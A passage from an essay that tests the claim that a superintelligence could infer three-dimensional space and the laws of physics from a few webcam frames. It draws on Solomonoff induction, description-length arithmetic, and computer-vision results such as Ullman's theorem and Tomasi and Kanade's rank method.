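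For a real system, they suggest adjusting the prices until the program gives the "right" answers, meaning the ones humans see. A program tuned this way is fitted to human perception, so its success tells us little about what a reasoner without human vision would conclude. They also suggest measuring how often different scenes give rise to different images and setting the prices accordingly. That would be prior knowledge too, but its source would be explicit.

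One can check whether an argument derives the number of spatial dimensions from the data by applying the same argument to images from worlds with different numbers of dimensions. A camera in a two-dimensional world would record a line of cells, and a comparable camera in a four-dimensional world would record a solid block of them. An argument that works from the data should give two dimensions in the first case and four in the second. If it gives three in both cases, the writer supplied that number.

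### The ray-traced apple

In 2022, a commenter called faul_sname defended the webcam claim on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in much more detail than Yudkowsky had. The commenter argued that inferring the laws of physics from one frame of a falling apple would be barely superhuman, and that a patient programmer with a decent computer could manage the first few steps. The table shows what each step mostly relies on.

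| Step | Mostly relies on |
|---|---|
| The bytes nearly repeat every 3 places and every 3,072 | mathematics |
| They form a grid of 1,024 by 512 cells with three channels | inductive bias |
| The grid is a 2D projection of a 3D space | mathematics for the idea; inductive bias or prior knowledge for preferring it |
| The space contains a ball, two planes and a lamp | mathematics for the rendering; prior knowledge for the choice of parts |
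| Colour fringes reveal that the channels measure one thing at different levels | mathematics for the fringes; prior knowledge for their meaning |
| Distorted edges reveal the shape of the lens | prior knowledge |
| The colours fit the blackbody curves of sunlight | prior knowledge |

One critic answered that the argument relied almost entirely on human priors. The critic said faul_sname was arguing towards a known conclusion and never explained why a reasoner would single out these hypotheses. faul_sname replied that a ray tracer needs geometry and linear algebra but no physics, and pointed to one written in 35 lines of code. The reply added that the reasoner could try many hypotheses and keep whichever fits best. This is a good answer for the early steps of the argument, but it gets steadily weaker for the later ones.

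The step from bytes to a grid relies little on borrowed human concepts. Anyone can measure how nearly a list repeats, whatever they call its entries, so the periods of 3 and 3,072 can be found from the data alone. The same reasoning can also lead to other kinds of grid. Data from a flat world would lack the longer repeat, and data from a camera that recorded solid blocks would have a third. The step does need the structural assumption that neighbouring cells tend to be alike.

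A second critic objected that someone still has to decide whether the decoded picture looks reasonable. A defender proposed choosing the width without anyone looking at the picture, by trying every width and keeping the one where neighbouring cells differ least. This rule doesn't help with the list 0, 0, 255, 255, because it gives a single row and a single column the same score, an average difference of 85, and ranks both above the two-by-two square, which scores 127.5 and could well be correct. With a million numbers, such accidents matter much less. The critic also pointed out that a picture and its mirror image get the same score, but this is fairly harmless here because gravity works the same way in a mirror.

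All this assumes the file holds plain pixel values. faul_sname acknowledged that decoding some compressed video might be harder than all the other steps combined, and that no intelligence could decode a well-encrypted file.

The next step matters most for three-dimensional space. faul_sname describes a projection without mentioning cameras. Given a point and a plane in a higher-dimensional space, the projection draws a line from the point through each cell of a grid on the plane and records something about what the line meets. This description still works if its terms are renamed. faul_sname expects a mathematically inclined alien to think of this projection within its first million hypotheses, and lists similar ones, such as a grid that slices through the objects, a grid that records distances, and versions that replace the plane with a cylinder, a sphere or a torus.

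This is a fair attempt at listing rivals, but every hypothesis on the list already places the grid in a three-dimensional space. A reasoner in a four-dimensional world, given one frame from a camera with a flat sensor, would wrongly conclude that space has three dimensions. Lines from a single point through a flat grid fill only a three-dimensional slice, however many dimensions the surrounding space has, so a four-dimensional ball with its centre in that slice would look just like an ordinary ball. Several frames of a moving object can carry more information about dimension.

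Another commenter suggested ruling out two dimensions on biological grounds. A digestive tract that ran through a flat animal would cut it in two, so a flat world with physics like ours might not support life. The commenter was assuming that whoever made the file eats. The same commenter conceded that a two-dimensional cellular automaton can carry out any computation, which would include simulating a mind.

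Preferring the hypothesis of a projection from three dimensions over its rivals depends on a ranking of hypotheses that nobody in the argument wrote down. faul_sname admitted having no special insight into what the ideal simplicity prior looks like.

faul_sname proposes a scene with a ball that reflects mostly red, a plane below that glows green, a plane above that glows blue, and a second ball that shines equally in all three channels. A computer can render this whatever the parts are called, but the choice of parts may still depend on human knowledge, because they correspond to an apple, a lawn, the sky and the sun, which faul_sname has seen and the alien has not. faul_sname answers that the alien would find these parts by tinkering. It would add, move and change shapes until the fit stopped improving, which would happen much later for a three-dimensional scene than for a flat painting.

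This is a real argument because it makes a testable prediction, but it still has to beat the flat rivals. One such rival describes the apple as a disc of radius r in which the brightness at a point x across and y up from the centre is ax + by + c√(r² − x² − y²), or zero where that is negative. With suitable values of a, b and c, this closely matches a matt ball under a distant lamp, and the formula contains no reference to space. faul_sname could reply that the square root is the ball's depth under another name, and that any short rule for a ball's shading may have to contain such a third coordinate. That seems to be the best case for this step, and it relies on simplicity alone.

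Shading often doesn't determine an object's shape. *From Shading to Local Shape* (2013) gives an example of four differently curved surfaces that produce the same image, each under its own lighting. The best-known example of this ambiguity is a bulge that looks the same as a hollow lit from a different direction. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) describes a stronger result for matt objects under point lights and a simplified camera. Some different scene, with different viewpoints and lights, always generates exactly the same set of images. A more general model of lighting removes this ambiguity, but even then the images determine the scene only up to a projective transformation, which can stretch and skew it.

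People resolve such ambiguities using what they know about the things they are looking at. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) describes a method that uses prior knowledge specific to faces. It assumes that faces are symmetrical, that the forehead and chin are at about the same depth, and that the range of depths is about twice the distance between the eyes. People's expectations about faces are strong enough that they see a hollow mask as bulging outwards, so a scene that looks right to a human judge can still be wrong.

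The steps about colour are weaker. Lenses bend different colours by different amounts, so the picture in one channel may be slightly larger than in another. A reasoner could discover this by comparing the channels, without any concept of light. Concluding that the three numbers measure the same kind of thing at different frequencies would take more. One critic objected that nobody could learn from the grid that its values stand for electromagnetic waves. This is a special case of the objection that a file can have clear structure without showing what its numbers measure. But faul_sname had said that "light" was only a convenient label and had not claimed that the reasoner would know about electromagnetism at this point.

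A more serious difficulty is that a camera reduces a spectrum to three numbers, and different spectra can give the same three. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (Fu, Souza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a real red pepper and a fake one. Two points on them have red, green and blue values of 86, 21, 10 and 86, 21, 8, although their spectra differ substantially at the red end. A neural network trained on a large set of images with full spectra predicted nearly the same spectrum for both peppers, and both predictions were wrong.

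Fu and colleagues also found, in faul_sname's favour, that the colour-dependent blur of a lens adds spectral information to the image, which helps to recover the spectrum if one models the lens accurately. But faul_sname's reasoner has to work out the lens from the same picture. It is supposed to do that from how edges are distorted, and the first critic asked how it would know what shape the edges should be. In a photograph of a brick wall, a single rule about bending might straighten hundreds of edges at once, and a preference for simplicity would favour that rule. An apple, a lawn and the sky, though, offer very little to straighten.

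The last step is that the colours would roughly match blackbody curves, which describe the light an ideal hot body gives off at each temperature. The first critic asked what "sunlight" and "blackbody radiation" could mean to such a reasoner, and titotal objects that an AI in this position would not know what temperature is. These objections are mostly about names, and faul_sname had already said that the reasoner would find equations that fit well, without the names.

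Listing alternatives to the blackbody curve weakens the argument more. A blackbody curve has two adjustable numbers, temperature and overall brightness, and a straight line also has two. The reasoner has three colour values to fit and doesn't know their frequencies. If it may choose the frequencies, either curve will fit well enough. The apple's skin and the camera's filters have also altered the light in unknown ways. We single out the blackbody curve because we know that the sun is hot.

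### The same checks on the sceptics

titotal thinks that no machine could get gravity from a few frames, but grants that it might get three-dimensional objects from two images of an apple that has turned slightly. In titotal's sketch, the machine notices matching patterns in the red areas of both images. Patterns near the middle have moved further than those near the edge, some have vanished on one side, and new ones have appeared on the other. Nothing similar has happened outside the red area. This would be enough to guess that the red thing is a solid object seen in projection.

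The geometry is sound. If a ball turns by 5 degrees, a mark facing the camera moves across the image by 8.7% of the ball's radius. A mark 60 degrees round moves by 4.0%, and one 80 degrees round by 1.1%. The same reasoning also works in a flat world, where a turning disc would appear as a line whose marks slow down towards the ends, and an observer would conclude that there are two dimensions.

titotal writes that the patterns "appear to be the same thing", but the machine has only two lists of numbers with similar stretches in different places. Treating those stretches as one patch that has moved assumes that things persist from one image to the next. A rival explanation is that no object exists and the cells of a screen changed their values.

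titotal could defend persistence by pointing out that "the same ball, turned by 5 degrees" is a far shorter description than a second picture from scratch. I think this defence works. But it is the same appeal to Occam's razor that faul_sname makes, and someone who accepts it for the turning apple needs a specific reason to reject it for the ray-traced scene. titotal also assumes from the start that the machine has somehow decoded the images.

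Elsewhere, titotal uses rival explanations very effectively. He shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, asks how a superintelligence could derive relativity from them, and then reveals that both are computer graphics from programs that contain no Newtonian gravity. The rival explanation in this case is the process that actually produced the pixels.

titotal then adds that Occam's razor would be even stronger in a simulation, because programming relativity into a scene with one apple would waste time and energy. This borrows a good deal from human life. A machine that has never encountered programmers, deadlines or electricity bills has no reason to expect whoever runs its world to economise.

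A similar problem arises when titotal invokes Occam's razor against Newton's law because the law would require an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A preference for short descriptions penalises long rules, not heavy objects, and 10²⁵ takes only a few symbols to write. Such a body seems extravagant to people partly because they are used to things the size of apples.

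### When a step fails

One of faul_sname's critics argued that people got ray tracers from physics, with a great deal of evidence, and not physics from ray tracers. That may be historically right, but humans reaching an idea first, or by one route, does not prove that another reasoner couldn't reach it by a different one.

Yudkowsky's essay on McDermott suggests a better question: could a reasoner regenerate a piece of knowledge if someone deleted it? The answer depends on how much is deleted. Yudkowsky expects to be able to prove Pythagoras's theorem again if every proof of it vanished from memory. If the theorem itself vanished too, Yudkowsky is less confident, but would expect to recover it if given a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and told that the third side was calculable. Being told this is a large hint, because the solver then knows there is a rule to look for, which is most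 of what the theorem's discoverer had to notice.

A failed check therefore shows a gap in the written argument that the writer has been filling with their own knowledge. The machine might still reach the conclusion without that knowledge. To argue that it would, a defender has to specify the language in which the machine writes its hypotheses and how far down the list the right one comes. faul_sname's guess that projection is among the first million hypotheses is a claim about that position, and it could be true in one language and badly wrong in another.

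## Counting assumptions in bits

Whether projection is among a reasoner's first million hypotheses depends on how the reasoner orders them. In 1964, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact way to weight hypotheses, now called Solomonoff induction. The reasoner picks a universal programming language, one that can express every possible computation, and treats each program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. A program of n bits (binary digits) gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The reasoner discards programs whose output contradicts the data and leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

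Suppose only three programs, of 10, 12 and 15 bits, reproduce everything seen so far. Their weights are 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 8 to 1. If the 10-bit and 15-bit programs print 1 next and the 12-bit program prints 0, the probability of a 1 is 33/41, or about 80%. An n-bit program's weight, 2⁻ⁿ, is also the chance of typing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so the weights are less arbitrary than they look.

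Under this scheme, every assumption takes some number of bits to state, and the data have to justify those bits. But the number depends on the language used to state the assumption, and a language can contain a great deal of knowledge that isn't counted.

### How knowledge hides in a language

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that prints the data x. Then for any two universal languages A and B,

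K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Anyone who has a short program in B can put the interpreter in front of it and run the pair in A. The same interpreter works for all data, so c does not depend on x. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the matching result for priors, which differ between two languages by no more than constant factors. Theorists have therefore tended to treat the choice as largely insignificant and to prove only theorems that hold for every universal language.

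A constant can still be enormous. A 1,000-bit interpreter allows two priors to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. *Solomonoff induction* points out that the order of choices also matters. For two fixed languages, the complexities per digit converge as the data grow without limit, but if the languages are chosen after the data, the complexities can differ by any amount.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that, for a short sequence, one can always find a language that predicts any chosen continuation. It argues that the problem shrinks as the sequence grows, and shrinks faster if one puts prior knowledge before the data, in the extreme case all of science. That is sensible advice for making good predictions, but the machine in the webcam argument is supposed to have no science to put there. More film doesn't always help either. When webcam footage can't distinguish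 two theories, such as Newton's gravity and Einstein's, the choice between them depends only on the language.

A programming language could have an instruction called SCENE, which takes a list of 3D shapes and lamps and prints the picture a camera would take of them. Using it might take 8 bits. In a language with only basic arithmetic, a programmer would have to write the renderer, which might take 9,000 bits. The first language therefore gives the idea of a 3D scene a prior probability about 10²⁷⁰⁰ times as high as the second does. Both languages are universal, and a calculation in either would appear to use only a preference for short programs.

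Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use *Hamlet* to show that the length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. The full text is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" specify all of it for a reader who has memorised the play. Ebtekar and colleagues use the term "information vantage point" for everything a reasoner can already draw on. They measure how much information a piece of code holds about some data by the number of bits it saves in describing them. If a picture takes 70,000 bits to describe without a certain library and 61,000 with it, the library holds 9,000 bits of information about the picture. They prove that a predictor can outdo Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only to the extent that its own code holds further information about the data, up to a small constant. They also prove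 that no short program can be expected to create such information from nothing.

This measures built-in help but does not separate bias from knowledge, since a square-root routine also saves bits. One can separate them by asking whether a routine would save as many bits on pictures from a four-dimensional world, as the square-root routine would but SCENE would not.

### What to ask of a neutral language

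Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a badly chosen language can make an agent perform very poorly. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a prior of Solomonoff's kind to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a language that gives great weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. The agent then follows the rule unless the reward it expects from doing so is close to zero. While it obeys, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so no evidence ever counts against it. If the agent's task is to guess digits and the rule gets only every third one right, the agent does worse than someone tossing a coin.

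A machine that only watches is better protected against a poor choice of language. When it predicts a sequence that some program can generate, it makes fewer mistakes than a multiple of that program's length, so changing the language adds a limited number of mistakes. But Leike and Hutter note that if a language has no programs shorter than m bits, this guarantee allows the first m predictions to all be wrong, and three frames could easily fall within that allowance.

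One could demand that any proposed language have a short interpreter written in some plain reference language, and that the reference language have a short interpreter written in the proposed one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference language. Their figures suggest that the demand is also rather weak. If the agent abandons its rule only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad language needs ten extra bits to run programs written in the reference language. An interpreter for the bad language, written in the reference language, needs to specify little beyond the reference language itself and the rule, which could be as simple as "do nothing".

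Attempts to find a natural choice of universal language by mathematics alone have failed so far. In 2010 Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for the distribution this process would settle into, but no such distribution exists. Averaging over all universal languages does not help either, because the average is another prior of the same class, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows.

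*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine, so that a message's complexity is the size of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. That may be objective, but it would be a very poor choice for testing whether a reasoner can derive physics, since our physics would determine the complexity of every hypothesis. The same paper reports that Solomonoff once found an objective universal machine and dismissed it because it had no prior information, though that lack is what would make it the right machine for the webcam argument.

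No language is perfectly neutral, but some requests are still reasonable. Whoever makes the argument should choose the language before seeing the data. Its instructions should also be ones that a designer in a four-dimensional world would have picked, such as addition, lists and loops, but not SCENE. Defenders of the webcam claim have suggested measuring simplicity in the programming language Python, and one of them estimates that general relativity takes under 10,000 bits to write in it. Python's core would probably pass the four-dimensional designer test, but its graphics libraries would not, so anyone who uses them should include their length in the count.

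The conclusion should also hold when the description language changes. If one hypothesis is shorter than another in language A by more than the combined length of the two interpreters between A and B, it is also shorter in B. A difference of 100,000 bits is therefore large enough to allow for a fairly large change of language, while a difference of 50 bits means very little.

### A flat picture against a 3D scene

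According to the ray-tracer argument from the 2022 forum thread, a 3D description of a photograph will be shorter than a flat one. A two-part code makes this comparison exact. The first part describes a model, and the second lists the corrections that turn the model's output into the actual data. The better hypothesis is the one with the shorter total length.

Two hypotheses could explain a set of pictures of a ball on a lawn. The flat hypothesis is a program that draws shaded discs and rectangles. The 3D hypothesis is a renderer with a list of shapes and lights, and a camera position for each picture. The numbers below are in bits and are invented for illustration.

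| | Flat picture | 3D scene |
|---|---|---|
| Program, stated once | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Shapes and lamps, stated once | 0 | 600 |
| Painted shapes or camera position, per picture | 1,600 | 100 |
| Corrections, per picture | 61,000 | 60,000 |
| Total for one picture | 63,600 | 69,700 |
| Total for 100 different views | 6,261,000 | 6,019,600 |

With one picture, the flat hypothesis gives a total description 6,100 bits shorter. The renderer describes the ball better and saves 1,900 bits on everything except the programs, but it is 8,000 bits longer than the painting program.

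For n pictures, the flat total is 1,000 + 62,600n bits and the 3D total is 9,600 + 60,100n bits. The 3D hypothesis is shorter when 2,500n exceeds 8,600, which is true from the fourth picture on. With a hundred views it is shorter by 241,400 bits, because it encodes the renderer and the scene only once. The views have to differ, because the flat program would store a hundred copies of the same picture as one picture and an instruction to repeat it.

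The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. A better flat rival could copy patches from the previous picture, as video compression does. If it then used only 60,500 bits for each picture after the first, the renderer would need 17 pictures to reach a shorter total, even without counting the rival's copying instructions. In the language with SCENE, the 3D program takes 8 bits instead of 9,000, and the 3D hypothesis is already 2,892 bits shorter on the first picture. Someone who found that one photograph was enough to establish three-dimensional space would have to check that the language did not already have it built in.

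Nobody in the thread measured the actual bit counts. A critic thought that a sufficiently detailed scene would take more bits than the original image file. faul_sname expected the opposite, because ray tracers are small and image files are large, but agreed that the whole argument would fail if the critic was right. faul_sname also acknowledged, as evidence against this view, that the best lossless photo compressors do not seem to work by building a scene. Another participant replied that nobody would run a cluster of graphics processors to save 500 bits. That may well explain how the compressors work, but it doesn't show whether the scene would take fewer bits than the image file.

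The example also shows why counting the million numbers in a frame overstates the evidence. Most of the bits in both totals are corrections for grass texture and sensor noise, which neither hypothesis can shorten much. Only the few thousand bits on which the hypotheses differ are evidence for one over the other.

### Having a hypothesis and finding it

The discussion so far assumes that someone has written both hypotheses down. A real machine would have to find them among a very large number of possible hypotheses.

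A critic in the thread estimated how hard that would be. A very compact ray tracer fits in about 64 bytes, or 512 bits, and there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ strings of that length. Suppose every atom in the Milky Way, about 10⁶⁸, computes for 100 years, or 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, and one atom takes a million seconds to check one program. The galaxy would then check about 3 × 10⁷¹ programs. That is enough to cover all programs of up to about 237 bits, just under 30 bytes, but the number of 64-byte strings is larger by a factor of 4 × 10⁸². The critic's more generous version uses every atom in the universe for 100 billion years, with each atom checking a program every nanosecond, and reaches only 44.6 bytes.

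A smarter schedule does not make exhaustive search practical. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a method that runs all programs side by side and gives the programs that begin with any particular string of n bits a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. The method eventually competes with every short and fast program, but each extra bit in a program's length doubles the slowdown.

The need to approximate also weakens the usual defence of the choice of language. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), proponents defend an arbitrary choice of language by saying that enough data will make it irrelevant, and they defend a method no computer can run by saying that one can approximate it. They cannot use both defences, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal.

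The best reply to the search figures is that no competent reasoner would search that way. A machine can build on simpler ideas and keep whatever helps. If it could assemble the 64-byte ray tracer in 16 steps of four bytes each, and recognise each correct step on finding it, it would need at most 16 × 2³², or about 69 billion, trials, which an ordinary computer could manage. But recognising the steps is difficult. Half a ray tracer usually produces meaningless output, so a search guided only by how well the output fits the pixels may get no sign that it is close.

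Another defender pointed out that a reasoner who has decoded the grid already has the idea of two-dimensional space, and that adding a third dimension takes far fewer than 64 bytes. The search could also favour mathematically elegant ideas, which would shorten it enormously. Suppose that a reasoner has a stock of 1,000 mathematical ideas and that a projected scene combines five of them. There are 10¹⁵ such combinations, and a machine that checked a billion a second would finish in under 12 days.

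But somebody has to put the right 1,000 ideas in the stock. The defender called elegance somewhat a priori, and part of it may be. A machine that had only ever worked on problems about numbers might learn to favor symmetry and reusable definitions, and might arrive at vectors and projections for the reasons Yudkowsky gives. But a machine that learned what counts as elegant from human textbooks would be relying on books people wrote after thousands of years of measuring fields and building houses in three dimensions, and those books give solid geometry a prominence it might not have elsewhere.

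The theorem that information cannot come from nothing does not settle whether a sense of elegance contains facts about our world. It concerns how well a method predicts with unlimited computing time, and a sense of elegance might save time without containing such facts. A better test is whether the sense of elegance favors a particular number of dimensions. A renderer can take that number as an input, and writing 3 takes about as many bits as writing 4. A preference for general renderers would be useful to an alien in a world with either number of dimensions. If the preference ranks three-dimensional renderers first, it probably comes from living in our world.

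### The cost of the camera

To predict pixels from a law of gravity, a hypothesis also has to specify where the camera is, which way it points, how its lens and sensor work, and in what order it writes the pixel values. People who discuss ideal learners call this part of a hypothesis its bridge rules.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, adds the length of the program that generates the universe to the length of the program that extracts one observer's data from it, and prefers the theory with the smallest sum. If only the first length counted, a program that prints every possible string would be an excellent theory of everything, since it is very short and its output includes our universe. But locating our universe in that output takes as many bits as describing it directly.

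Hutter estimates that specifying our own location takes about 111 bits: 75 to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick the Earth out of eight planets, and 33 to pick one person out of seven billion. A rough program of known physics takes far more, about 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), though Hutter thinks it might compress to a tenth of that.

These figures are probably too low for the webcam. Numbering the stars requires a routine that recognises a star in the simulated universe, and the 111 bits do not include one. Coordinates avoid that problem, and only about 330 bits would fix a place in the observable universe to the nearest metre and a time to the nearest second. But if quantum events are truly random, the laws and starting conditions do not determine that an apple will be hanging in front of this camera, so the hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that.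 It also needs bits to describe the camera.

In an online debate about titotal's essay, one commenter argued that the bridge rules would be much more complex than the laws. Another thought a megabyte would plausibly cover them and did not see that as a major obstacle. A megabyte is more than the 921,600 bytes in an uncompressed webcam frame, so a hypothesis with bridge rules that long would be longer than a plain list of the pixels. Three frames hold 2.8 megabytes before compression, but they are nearly identical, so an ordinary compressor might well get them below one megabyte.

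The first commenter also guessed that an ideal learner watching an apple fall would put most of its probability on laws more complicated than Newton's, with simpler bridge rules. The arithmetic makes this quite plausible. Suppose, again with partly invented numbers, that the true laws take 16,000 bits and the bridge to this webcam takes 50,000. In a rival hypothesis, the world is a grid of coloured cells, where patches accelerate downwards and change their shading according to special rules. Its laws take 25,000 bits, but its bridge takes only 2,000, because the world it describes already has the form of the webcam's picture. The rival's laws are 9,000 bits longer than the true ones, but its total is 39,000 bits shorter.

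Hutter illustrates the general condition with an example from astronomy. A Sun-centred model needs an extra calculation to work out how the sky looks from a moving Earth. If it and an Earth-centred model both fitted the observations perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be preferable only if its laws were simpler by more than the length of that calculation. In practice the Sun-centred model also fitted better, so it needed fewer corrections.

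The true laws can overcome the webcam rival in the same way. If they saved 100 bits of corrections per frame, they would make up the difference in 390 frames and lead after that. If both hypotheses predicted the frames equally well, no amount of film from that camera would be enough. Moving the camera would help more. The true laws would stay the same and only a small part of the bridge would change, while the grid hypothesis would need new rules for how every patch shifts and changes shape.

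## What three images can establish about space and gravity

Turning an object in front of a fixed camera changes the picture in the same way as moving the camera around it. In 1979 the vision researcher Shimon Ullman proved that three such views can be enough to recover an object's shape. The result is geometric, so it doesn't depend on the language in which a reasoner writes its hypotheses. A related result makes it possible to count the dimensions of space. Three frames establish much less about gravity.

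### Shape from three views

Ullman's theorem assumes orthographic projection, a simplified camera model that keeps each point's horizontal and vertical position and drops its depth. This is a good approximation when an object is small compared with its distance from the lens. The theorem applies to points that move rigidly, meaning the distances between them never change. As stated in *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points* (Longuet-Higgins, 1991), three orthographic views of four such points, not all in one plane, determine their arrangement and the relative directions of the views, up to a reflection in the image plane.

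Counting unknowns and measurements shows why this works. *On Ullman's theorem in computer vision* (Knill and Ramirez-Herran, 2007) begins with three points, places one at the origin and uses the first image as the reference. That image gives the horizontal and vertical positions of the other two points. The eight remaining unknowns are those points' depths and three angles for each of the other two images. Those images supply eight measurements, two coordinates for each of the two points in each image, which narrow the shape to a finite number of alternatives, typically 64. A fourth point adds one unknown depth and four measurements, and the surplus reduces the alternatives to two, which are mirror images.

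The surplus of equations over unknowns also makes the theorem a test of rigidity. The surplus is three for four points and 291 for 100 points. Points that moved independently would almost never satisfy all the equations, and Ullman put the probability at zero. Listing where 100 points appear in three images takes 600 numbers, while describing a rigid body and its three views takes 309. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours the rigid body, provided the rules for projecting it into images do not add too much to the description.

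The probability of zero assumes that nobody arranged the points. Bennett, Hoffman and colleagues (1989), in *Structure from two orthographic views of rigid motion*, note that dots on a flat video screen can imitate a rigid three-dimensional object.

### Counting dimensions

Ullman's theorem assumes three dimensions. One can test that assumption with a result from Tomasi and Kanade's *Shape and Motion from Image Streams under Orthography* (1992). They put the tracked positions into a table with one column per point and two rows per frame, one for horizontal positions and one for vertical positions. They then subtract each row's average from its entries, which removes any overall shift of the object in the picture. If the body is rigid and the measurements are noiseless, the resulting table has rank at most three, meaning that one can build every row from at most three of them by multiplying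 those rows by constants and adding the results.

For example, suppose that five points on a rigid body, A to E, have these coordinates in its first position:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (across) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y (up) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| z (depth) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Frame 1 shows x and y. Before frame 2, the body turns by about 37 degrees around a vertical axis, an angle with a cosine of 0.8 and a sine of 0.6. Positions across become 0.8x + 0.6z and heights stay the same. For frame 3, the body goes back to its first position and turns by the same angle around a horizontal axis, so heights become 0.8y + 0.6z and positions across are as they were in frame 1. The camera therefore records four different rows:

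| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, across | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame 1, up | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Frame 2, across | 2.2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Frame 3, up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | −1 | −2.4 |

A machine with only these measurements can discover that the last row equals the third row minus 0.8 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. For point A, this gives 2.2 − 1.6 + 0 = 0.6. Every row is a linear combination of the same three rows, so the rank is three.

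In a four-dimensional world the points would have another coordinate, w, which might be 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0. If the turn before frame 3 mixed height with w instead of z, the last row would be 0.6, 0.6, 1, −2.2, 0. No combination of the other three rows gives this row. The row from frame 2 cannot be part of one, because it is the only one of the three that is not zero at E, where the new row is zero. The other two rows have opposite entries for A and B, so any combination of them does too, but the new row has 0.6 for both. The rank is therefore four, although the images are still two-dimensional.

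A rigid body in d dimensions gives a rank of at most d, because every row is a weighted sum of the same d lists of coordinates. After the averages are subtracted, the rank must also be less than the number of points, so telling three dimensions from four takes at least five points. With exact measurements, two frames could be enough, since they supply the four rows needed for a rank of four. A third frame adds two more rows, which can be used to check the result.

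This argument gives different results for worlds with different numbers of dimensions, as it should. In a flat world, where each frame is a single line of cells, the rank is at most two, a case Tomasi and Kanade had worked out in 1990. In a four-dimensional world, a camera that records solid blocks gives three rows per frame, and the rank can reach four. This result depends on the kind of camera, though. The projection that faul_sname described would show only a three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional world, so nobody could track points that disappeared as they turned out of the slice.

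Real measurements contain noise, so the rank is never exactly three. Tomasi and Kanade split the table into independent patterns of decreasing strength and look for a large drop after the third. They filmed a model building for 150 frames and tracked 388 points on it. Their computed camera rotation was within 0.4 degrees of the true value in every frame, and the distances they checked on the model were accurate to about a millimetre. These results show that the method works well on real film, but they did not use it to discover the number of dimensions. They designed the program to keep the three strongest patterns because they knew that space has three dimensions.

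### What the count assumes

The count only works if the points have been matched, so that column A refers to the same spot in every frame. Tomasi and Kanade's tracker compared small windows of pixels, and it dropped 42 of its 430 points because their appearance changed too much. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that the changing patterns on a falling apple don't show that the world is three-dimensional unless the observer understands how light interacts with objects. The rank calculation needs no theory of light because it uses only positions, but the objection does apply to matching. A highlight on a shiny apple slides across the skin as the apple turns, and a tracker that mistook it for a mark on the skin would record false positions.

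The body also has to be rigid. Wolf and Shashua (2002), in *On Projection Matrices Pk→P2, k=3,...,6, and their Applications in Computer Vision*, show how to treat several moving objects as one rigid object in a higher-dimensional space. Suppose two flat patches slide past each other on a table, and every point on one patch is given a third coordinate of 0 and every point on the other a third coordinate of 1. The sliding then looks like the effect of depth, and the rank is three even though no depth is involved. Tomasi and Kanade also require lengths to stay fixed from frame to frame. The patches can meet this condition in two frames, but not in three if their relative position differs in each. Rigidity would help a learner in a world with any number of dimensions, so it is a structural assumption rather than knowledge of our world.

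A real lens only approximates orthographic projection. If an apple 8 centimetres wide is one metre away, its nearest point is 4 centimetres closer than its rim, so the lens magnifies that point about 4% more. Longuet-Higgins describes a method for ordinary perspective cameras that converges quickly on the right shape. The method becomes too sensitive to measurement errors when the four points are nearly in one plane or the images are very similar.

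Finally, the object has to turn, which is a problem for the falling apple. If it falls without turning, every point on it moves by the same amount in the image. Subtracting the averages then makes all the frames identical, so the table has only two different rows and its rank is two. Three frames then carry no more information about depth than one.

Perspective helps a little in telling a round apple from a flat disc, because nearer points move further across the image. An apple released from rest falls about 22 millimetres in the fifteenth of a second between the first frame and the third. If it is one metre from a webcam with a focal length of 600 pixels, its rim moves 13.1 pixels and its nearest point 13.6, a difference of only half a pixel. An apple spinning once a second would be much easier to tell from a disc, because it would turn by 24 degrees in that time.

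### One view or two

From a single viewpoint, even the amount of depth is uncertain. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, consider a matt surface whose depth at each point of the image is f(x, y), and replace that depth with

λf(x, y) + μx + νy,

where λ flattens or stretches the surface and μ and ν tilt it. They prove that if one also moves the lamp and adjusts how light or dark the surface is at each point, the new surface gives exactly the same image, shadows included. This is why a shallow carving can look fully round from the front. More images from the same position under other lamps do not help, because every lamp for the original surface has a counterpart for the altered one. Knowing the surface's own shade and the strength of the lamps reduces the possibilities to two, and the shadows that one part casts on another can then decide between them. But that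 is information from outside the images.

These surfaces differ in how much relief they have, but none is flat, because λ cannot be zero. A flat print of the photograph is a separate rival explanation that the theorem does not cover.

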